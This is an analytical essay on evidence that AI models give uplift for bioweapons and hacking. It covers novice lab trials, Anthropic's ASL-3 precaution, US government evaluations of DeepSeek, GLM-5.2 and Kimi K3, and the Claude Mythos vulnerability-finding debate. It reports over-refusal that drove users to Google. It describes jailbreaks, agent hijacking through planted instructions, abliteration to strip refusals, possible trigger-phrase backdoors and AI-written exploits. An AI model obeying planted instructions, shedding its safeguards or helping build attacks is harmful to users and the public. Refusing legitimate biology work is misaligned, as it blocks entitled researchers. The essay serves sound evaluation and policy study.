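Twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The top of that range is close to the gain OpenAI measured among its experts, though the scales differ, so the two studies may not have disagreed. Walsh noted that RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, which went well beyond what an experiment about planning could show.

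Safeguards also hindered RAND's teams. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. RAND did not name either model, so nobody else could check whether a less restrictive version would have done better.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds. One, made up of people who knew language models well but had no biological background, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. The score apparently came from careful reading of published research rather than from the model, and the team's plan did not go through a round of review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The other two teams knew little about biology or AI, and they came last and third from last even though both had a model. That suggests a model could not make up for their lack of knowledge,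 but RAND had no similar team without a model for comparison.

By the end of 2024 the sceptics had a reasonable case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access alone, and that information is only one part of what an attacker needs. A month later, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that rapid gains on tests were making large-scale risks harder to rule out for the next models.

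RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which had the opposite message from its earlier study. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

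They also attacked the sceptics' best argument, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing and struggle to put into words. Their counterexample was a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to make a bomb. He did this years before chatbots existed, so the case suggests that determined people can sometimes manage without a teacher, but it doesn't show how much a model would help.

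Between the two RAND papers, the models improved and the method changed. Mouton and colleagues tested whether people made better plans with a model than without one. Brent and McKelvey tested whether the model's guidance was accurate, and had no comparison group. Instructions that anyone could find online would therefore count as evidence of danger in the second study but not in the first. The standard of proof also differed, since a few good conversations could support the second study's conclusion, while the first study looked for a statistical difference between teams.

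Because all three changed at once, the two papers can't show that models became dangerous between 2023 and 2024. Repeating the original exercise with the newer models would have been a much better test. Brent and McKelvey established only that models could by then explain a hazardous procedure correctly, so sceptics could no longer base their case on models being unable to do so.

### Exam scores and laboratory skill

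The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in April 2025, gave those worried about this risk better evidence. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, often with an image to interpret, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took it. This result was harder to dismiss than a high mark on a textbook exam, because models were expected to be weak at solving practical problems.

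A model that answers a virologist's question well may be of little use to a beginner. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask, which details matter or when an answer is wrong. Even with a correct answer, the beginner still has to do the laboratory work.

Developers now acknowledge the gap themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". It reports results for only the 107 text questions out of 279, because the others need images, so its score can't be compared directly with one from the full test. Under the STREAM reporting standard, developers should state this kind of detail.

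### Active Site's laboratory trial

In summer 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned novices in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people) (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teacher and no written protocol. The models ran without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology.

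The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stood in for producing a virus from its genetic code. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of that sequence as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

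Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the table of full results, a success ratio above 1 favours the AI group, and each 95% interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Task | Difference in success rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Success ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
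| Core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Keeping cells alive | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

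A sceptic can cite the first row. Novices using some of the best models of the time, with no filters, did no better than the group without AI on the outcome the researchers had set out to measure. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell over the weeks. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

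Someone who is worried can cite most of the other rows. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and successfully completed the cell task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. For the core sequence, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate was above 1 because the statistical model also used the other results, including those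 from easier tasks. That is reasonable if help with easier tasks carries over to harder ones, but the trial didn't establish that it does.

The dispute over OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons is also relevant here. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at the cell task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task tested a separate skill. If they had divided the 0.05 threshold by their four secondary outcomes, it would have fallen to 0.0125 and the result would not have been significant. Leaving out people who stopped attending also weakens the comparison, because the two groups are no longer exactly those formed by random assignment.

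The trial's main weakness was that the work proved too hard. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but completion rates were near 6%. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence that those models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

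The trial may also understate what a more skilful user could get from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. However, people who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Active Site also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

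The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and they published their code, so outsiders can check far more than in the RAND study.

These results come from models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that held their participants back. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks, so they can't supply the missing evidence on current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* relies on question tests for its virology results, and higher scores on those would not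 show whether novices now do better at the bench. Researchers could find that out by repeating the Active Site trial with current models.

### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for a laboratory trial. It released the model under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which adds protection against theft of the model and filters against help with weapons. In Anthropic's own trial, people with the model had done about 2.5 times as well as people without it on tasks about acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

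This reversed the burden of proof. In the 2024 studies doubt had counted in the model's favour, and now it counted against the model.

Other developers took similar steps. In June 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI then placed ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run code, at that level. NTI's *Risky Business* says this meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

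The case for precaution is that missing a real danger could lead to a pandemic, which would be far worse than the blocked questions and extra expense of a false alarm. OpenAI argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Active Site's combined estimate was an 85.5% chance that the models helped at all. That falls short of the usual statistical standard, but on this argument it is high enough to act on.

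A rule that required proof from such a trial before adding safeguards would also usually delay them until developers had released newer models. Active Site began its trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after newer models had come out. Public evidence will also remain limited because governments and companies keep much of the evidence confidential and the most realistic tests are often illegal, as the first *International AI Safety Report* explained.

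The case against safeguards on AI models is also serious. Legitimate biologists ask many of the questions that an attacker would ask, so filters that stop attackers can also hinder biologists. Safeguards on one company's model do little if an attacker can use another. One of the models that gave Brent and McKelvey accurate guidance was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already released for anyone to download. If laboratory work is the hardest part of making a weapon, as the sceptics maintain, controls on materials and equipment might prevent more harm than controls on chatbots.

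The most serious problem with "cannot rule out" is that no experiment can prove an effect is exactly zero, so a developer that takes the phrase literally could never remove a safeguard. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the Active Site trial, and Anthropic could truthfully have repeated its statement afterwards. The developer also decides for itself how much doubt justifies a safeguard, so a cautious company might restrict a harmless model for years, while a less cautious one could declare itself confident after a few weak tests.

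On balance, Anthropic's decision was reasonable. The possible harm was extreme, the company's own trial had found a sizeable gain, and the safeguards did not affect most uses of the model. But this reasoning needs a limit, and one could be set the way drug trials do it. To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

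Applied to Active Site's core sequence, that method rules out a tripling of novices' success rate but not a doubling, because the interval for the success ratio ends at 2.62. Ruling out a doubling would take about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had. This assumes that AI made no difference, that 6.6% of novices succeeded, and that the researchers wanted an 80% chance of ruling it out. Tasks that more novices could finish would reduce the number of people needed, but would be less realistic.

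The limit could also be an absolute number of capable people. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the danger if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The upper end of Active Site's interval for the core sequence is a rise of 6.9 points. If the limit were ten points, and the harmless tasks were a fair substitute, the models of mid-2025 would have passed the test. If the limit were a doubling, they would have failed it on the same data. Because the choice of limit can change the result, a developer would have to make it before seeing the data.

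## DeepSeek's models, tested by a rival and by the US government

Three months before Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised a DeepSeek model over biological weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had just released R1, a cheap and capable model with open weights. In an interview published on 5 February by the podcast *ChinaTalk* (Schneider, 2025), Amodei described tests that Anthropic ran on DeepSeek's models. The tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks.

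Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done more or less the worst of any model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

Amodei did not name the model version, give a score, list the other models or explain the grading. He also didn't say whether Anthropic had tested the downloaded weights or DeepSeek's online service, which might have had its own filters. Anthropic seems to have published nothing to support the claim, and DeepSeek seems not to have responded publicly. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, a repost of a news report, describes the test as one that Anthropic runs routinely.

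Amodei had reasons to criticise DeepSeek. In the same interview he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China and said that Anthropic's main competitors were companies that release strong models. But he also conceded that the model was not yet dangerous, and this claim is easier to believe because it weakened his case.

### Missing safeguards and dangerous knowledge

Anthropic's test was meant to measure what a model knows, but Amodei reported that the model did not refuse. That doesn't establish what the model knows, because a model can answer every dangerous question and still get the answers wrong.

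Suppose one model answers all of a hundred dangerous questions but gets only five right. A second model would get 60% right but refuses 92 of the hundred, so it also gives about five correct answers (8 × 0.6 = 4.8). An evaluator who counts refusals will rate the first model as much less safe, although a user learns about the same amount from either. But if the second model has open weights, someone can retrain it to stop refusing and get sixty correct answers. For open-weight models, knowledge therefore matters more than refusals, which mainly show how much work an attacker must do.

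Better evidence about R1's knowledge came from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report. This result measures capability, though only on an exam.

### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The US government published much more than Anthropic had. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using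 the company's service.

CAISI included these scores, in percent, in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it carried out in November and published in December:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
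| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model by 30 points or more on the hacking tests but by about one point on MMLU-Pro.

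CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could misuse or manipulate the models. When given a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Agents running R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to obey such instructions, and in a simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. NIST's summary gave only the ratio, which would be the same if the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%, so it doesn't show how often the agents were hijacked.

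The jailbreak result partly supports Amodei because it also points to weak safeguards. But CAISI tested a later model on a different set of requests, and it used a jailbreak, so the result can't confirm that the earlier model had no blocks at all.

### The choice of comparison and the politics

CAISI mainly compared DeepSeek's best model with whichever American model did best on each benchmark. That is a fair way to judge which country is ahead. But a company that wants a model it can download and run would compare V3.1 with gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests in the table and Opus 4 on three.

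The choice of American models also affects the safety comparison. Hansen (2025) pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI also tested no models from Google or Meta, and three of the four American models it did test came from OpenAI, so the results can't support a claim about American models in general.

CAISI had even less evidence for its conclusion about cost. It announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was a single American model that cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

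The Trump administration had ordered the evaluation as part of its AI Action Plan. When it was published, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to Axios, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI was more careful. As Hansen noted, it warned that the results were preliminary and did not endorse any model.

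Lutnick also used "dangerous" in a different sense from Amodei. A model that is easily hijacked is risky for its own users, even if poor hacking scores make it less useful to an attacker. A ban on government devices might protect those users, but it would not stop an attacker who had downloaded the weights.

### How CAISI's method and verdict changed

CAISI doesn't seem to have answered these criticisms directly, but its later work deals with several of them. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also included tests whose questions were not public, and checked its set-up by reproducing the GPQA score that DeepSeek had reported.

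It also published a rule for choosing the American model in the cost comparison. The rule excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

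pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

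By this measure V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. On the public GPQA test, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on PortBench, a private programming test, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or it may have reported the tests that suited its model. CAISI's results are consistent with either explanation.

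The "eight months behind" figure is also an average that weights five subjects equally. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. Someone worried about hacking would give mathematics little weight and might estimate a different lag.

CAISI's verdict on security also changed in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company and treats capability and safeguards separately. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although American closed models resisted longer when CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model. The weakness found in DeepSeek's models therefore does not apply to Chinese models in general.

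GLM-5.2's safeguards worked unevenly. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. But the biology test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so like Amodei's claim it doesn't show how much the model knew.

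### What open weights let others check

A developer can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't alter weights that someone has already downloaded. A critic who downloaded R1 can test the same model years later without DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek can't quietly correct that copy before the retest.

CAISI has kept its hijacking, biology and malicious-request tests private, as well as its programming test, PortBench. Outsiders can rerun GLM-5.2 on the public mathematics and hacking benchmarks, but they would need to build their own tests to check the most contentious findings. No outside group seems to have reproduced CAISI's security findings about DeepSeek. The reproductions on record are CAISI's own, and they confirmed developers' scores on a few public tests, though PortBench gave less favourable results.

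The American models' scores are harder to check. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of those models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which kept refusals from lowering the scores. The public can't use those versions, so an outsider could repeat GLM-5.2's score on a hacking test and still be unable to repeat the American score it was compared with.

For the safeguards tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on but ran the Chinese models without any added filters. This matches what someone would get by paying for the American service or installing the Chinese model. The comparison would be a poor way to judge how careful the Chinese developers are, because their own online services may include filters. CAISI warned that tests of those services might give different results.

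CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2's weights, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not seriously harmed performance. Mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A useful claim about an open model therefore has to identify the exact weights and how the evaluator ran them, as well as the prompts, harness and safeguards that any test report should include.

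It also has to state whether anyone has modified the model. Users can remove a model's refusals with a method called abliteration, or train it further on a hazardous subject. CAISI tested no such versions, and described its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models. The capability scores are limited in the same way, since further training could raise them. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score for building attacks, though, because it refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

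The timing of an assessment matters most before a model's weights are released, when a warning could still affect the release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two institutes ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report that month had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little.

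K3 also broke completely through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which may have limited K3's performance. Anyone with the weights and a comparable network can now test K3 with a higher cap.

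The think-tank report that gave R1's virology score also proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The K3 assessment took a week and covered only hacking. A 72-hour deadline would produce earlier warnings, but they would be based on even fewer tests.

### The government as accuser

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This gives it a conflict of interest when it compares American systems with those of adversaries.

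In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order for the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still appeared the next month. If the centre keeps publishing on Chinese models but withholds its work on American ones, the public would get a distorted picture even if each report were accurate.

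An Associated Press investigation in November raised further doubts. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Later that month, however, the centre requested comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

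The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has made an accusation that is harder to test. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, it warned that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That could be true, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase, and most tests would miss it. But if a clean result never counts in a model's favour, no Chinese developer can disprove the accusation. The committee could make it testable by naming the behaviour it suspects and the conditions that would trigger it. Because the weights are public, researchers outside the US government could then look for that behaviour too.

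## Claude Mythos Preview and its sceptics, 2026

Amodei and CAISI had warned about a competitor's models, but in April 2026 Anthropic warned about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders accused the company of exaggerating, and rivals and some security experts doubted that the model was a major advance in hacking ability. Evaluators and companies with access to the model mostly supported some part of Anthropic's claim.

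### What Anthropic claimed

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the program should forbid, such as running the attacker's own code. Many flaws cannot be used this way because at worst they crash the program.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic rated thousands of its finds as serious. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report, which another copy of the model then reviewed. The search of OpenBSD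 took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

The claims about exploits were more striking. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Mythos also wrote, without human help, an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a FreeBSD server. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. This last claim concerns uplift to novices, but it rests on anecdotes.

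Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos to start with existing models, which they called "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at exploiting them. They did not claim that only Mythos could find flaws. Participants in the later argument often overlooked their advice.

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations.

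The claims were hard to check. Few outsiders could use the model, and Anthropic could not safely describe more than 99% of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed them. It instead published hashes of its reports on these flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it or produce a different document that matches. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. But the hash alone does not show what a report contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the file could be empty.

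Anthropic also paid security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic calculated that, if this rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand additional critical flaws. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic sends the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

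### The commercial interests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Marketing is a plausible motive, but withholding a model also loses sales, and Altman was criticising a direct competitor. A month later OpenAI restricted a model of its own, which made it harder for the company to argue that such restrictions were only marketing. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that only vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a source described as roughly on par with Mythos.

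AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, had a different interest. It uses models from several developers, so it gains if customers believe, as its founder Stanislav Fort argued, that the software around a model matters more than the model. AISLE had a record to support this argument, including 15 vulnerabilities it found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, before Mythos appeared.

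### AISLE's test of the showcased flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight small or cheap models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Fort told them that the function handled data from the network and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder to analyse. It depends on a number so large that a comparison gives the wrong result, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole sequence of steps. Another, Qwen3 32B, assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labelled the OpenBSD code "robust".

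Critics replied that finding the right function among millions of lines of code was the hard part, and AISLE had done it for the models. Fort listed the same limitation and acknowledged that some prompts had included hints. AISLE answered that any good scanning system narrows the search before the model looks closely, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. That is true, but such a system still passes the model many pieces of harmless code along with the flawed one, and the test of eight models did not show what they would do with the harmless code.

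Fort conceded more about exploits. The attack on FreeBSD needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for about 304, so Mythos split the attack across 15 network requests. None of AISLE's models proposed this when asked how to get around the limit. Several proposed other methods, but AISLE did not run them. Fort thought Mythos's inventiveness was what set it apart, but argued that defenders need this less often than they need to find and fix flaws. Anthropic had said that older models were good at finding flaws, and AISLE agreed that Mythos was better at exploiting them, so the two companies disagreed much less than their headlines suggested.

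### False alarms

Suppose a model flags every flawed snippet of code and half the clean ones. It would score 100% on a test that used only flawed snippets. But if one snippet in 1,000 is flawed, the model raises about 500 false alarms for each correct one, so about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. A person who spent ten minutes checking each alarm would need about 83 hours to find each real flaw.

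In general, if a share π of snippets is flawed, and the model flags a share s of the flawed ones and f of the clean ones, the chance that an alarm is correct is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. If a model misses half the flaws but flags only 1% of clean snippets, about 5% of its alarms are correct, which is about 24 times the share for the model that misses nothing. A model that catches every flaw would have to flag only one clean snippet in 1,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

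AISLE's original post did include one piece of clean code, a short program that looks open to a common database attack but is safe. Many models called it vulnerable, among them several expensive ones. Then a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE called this a fair test and, on 9 April, added results for both versions, with three runs of each:

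| Model | Flawed code: correct alarms | Repaired code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The six models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code, a higher rate than in the example. Repaired code is unusually difficult because it closely resembles the flawed version, so the rate on ordinary clean code should be lower. But GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. Three runs without one are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, and the same model had failed on the safe database program. None of the six models was right every time on both the repaired code and the database program.

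### Scanning without being told where to look

AISLE then answered its critics with a better experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* introduced a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws and reviews its findings several times, rejecting those that fail.

AISLE tested six models on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. This was a large improvement, but the second figure counts only false reports of that flaw and leaves out anything else the scanner might have wrongly reported in the same file.

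The scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, gives a better idea of the noise, as hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from stronger coding tools, and reported several real bugs. The FreeBSD maintainer responsible for the affected code confirmed one of them. Another was a 26-year-old memory error whose severity the FreeBSD security team had yet to judge. The scans and experiments cost under $100 in total. Fort acknowledged that this simple scanner would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found.

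The outside researcher clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that fit on a home computer, and wrote in *System Over Model, Tested* that a single file "isn't a real test". The first run with each model failed to report the showcased flaw. On repeated runs, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14. Anyone who had stopped after one run would have wrongly concluded that the models could not find the flaw.

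Checking the findings again did not eliminate the false alarms. Gemma's first run reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the showcased flaw. An extra step, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach each flaw, cut the 30 to five. That step also kept the showcased flaw when clearbluejar fed it in. The researcher has a commercial interest, since they teach a course on building such systems, but they published the code and the results.

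AISLE was therefore right that cheap models could find at least some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though, as its critics said, eight correct answers out of eight did not establish this. Much of the work was discarding false alarms, and good software around the model could do part of it, much as Project Naptime's tools had raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores in 2024.

### UK AISI's results

The most independent early evidence about Mythos came from UK AISI, a government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles that require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

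UK AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would have fallen to Mythos by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence of improvement because it reflects how far every attempt got.

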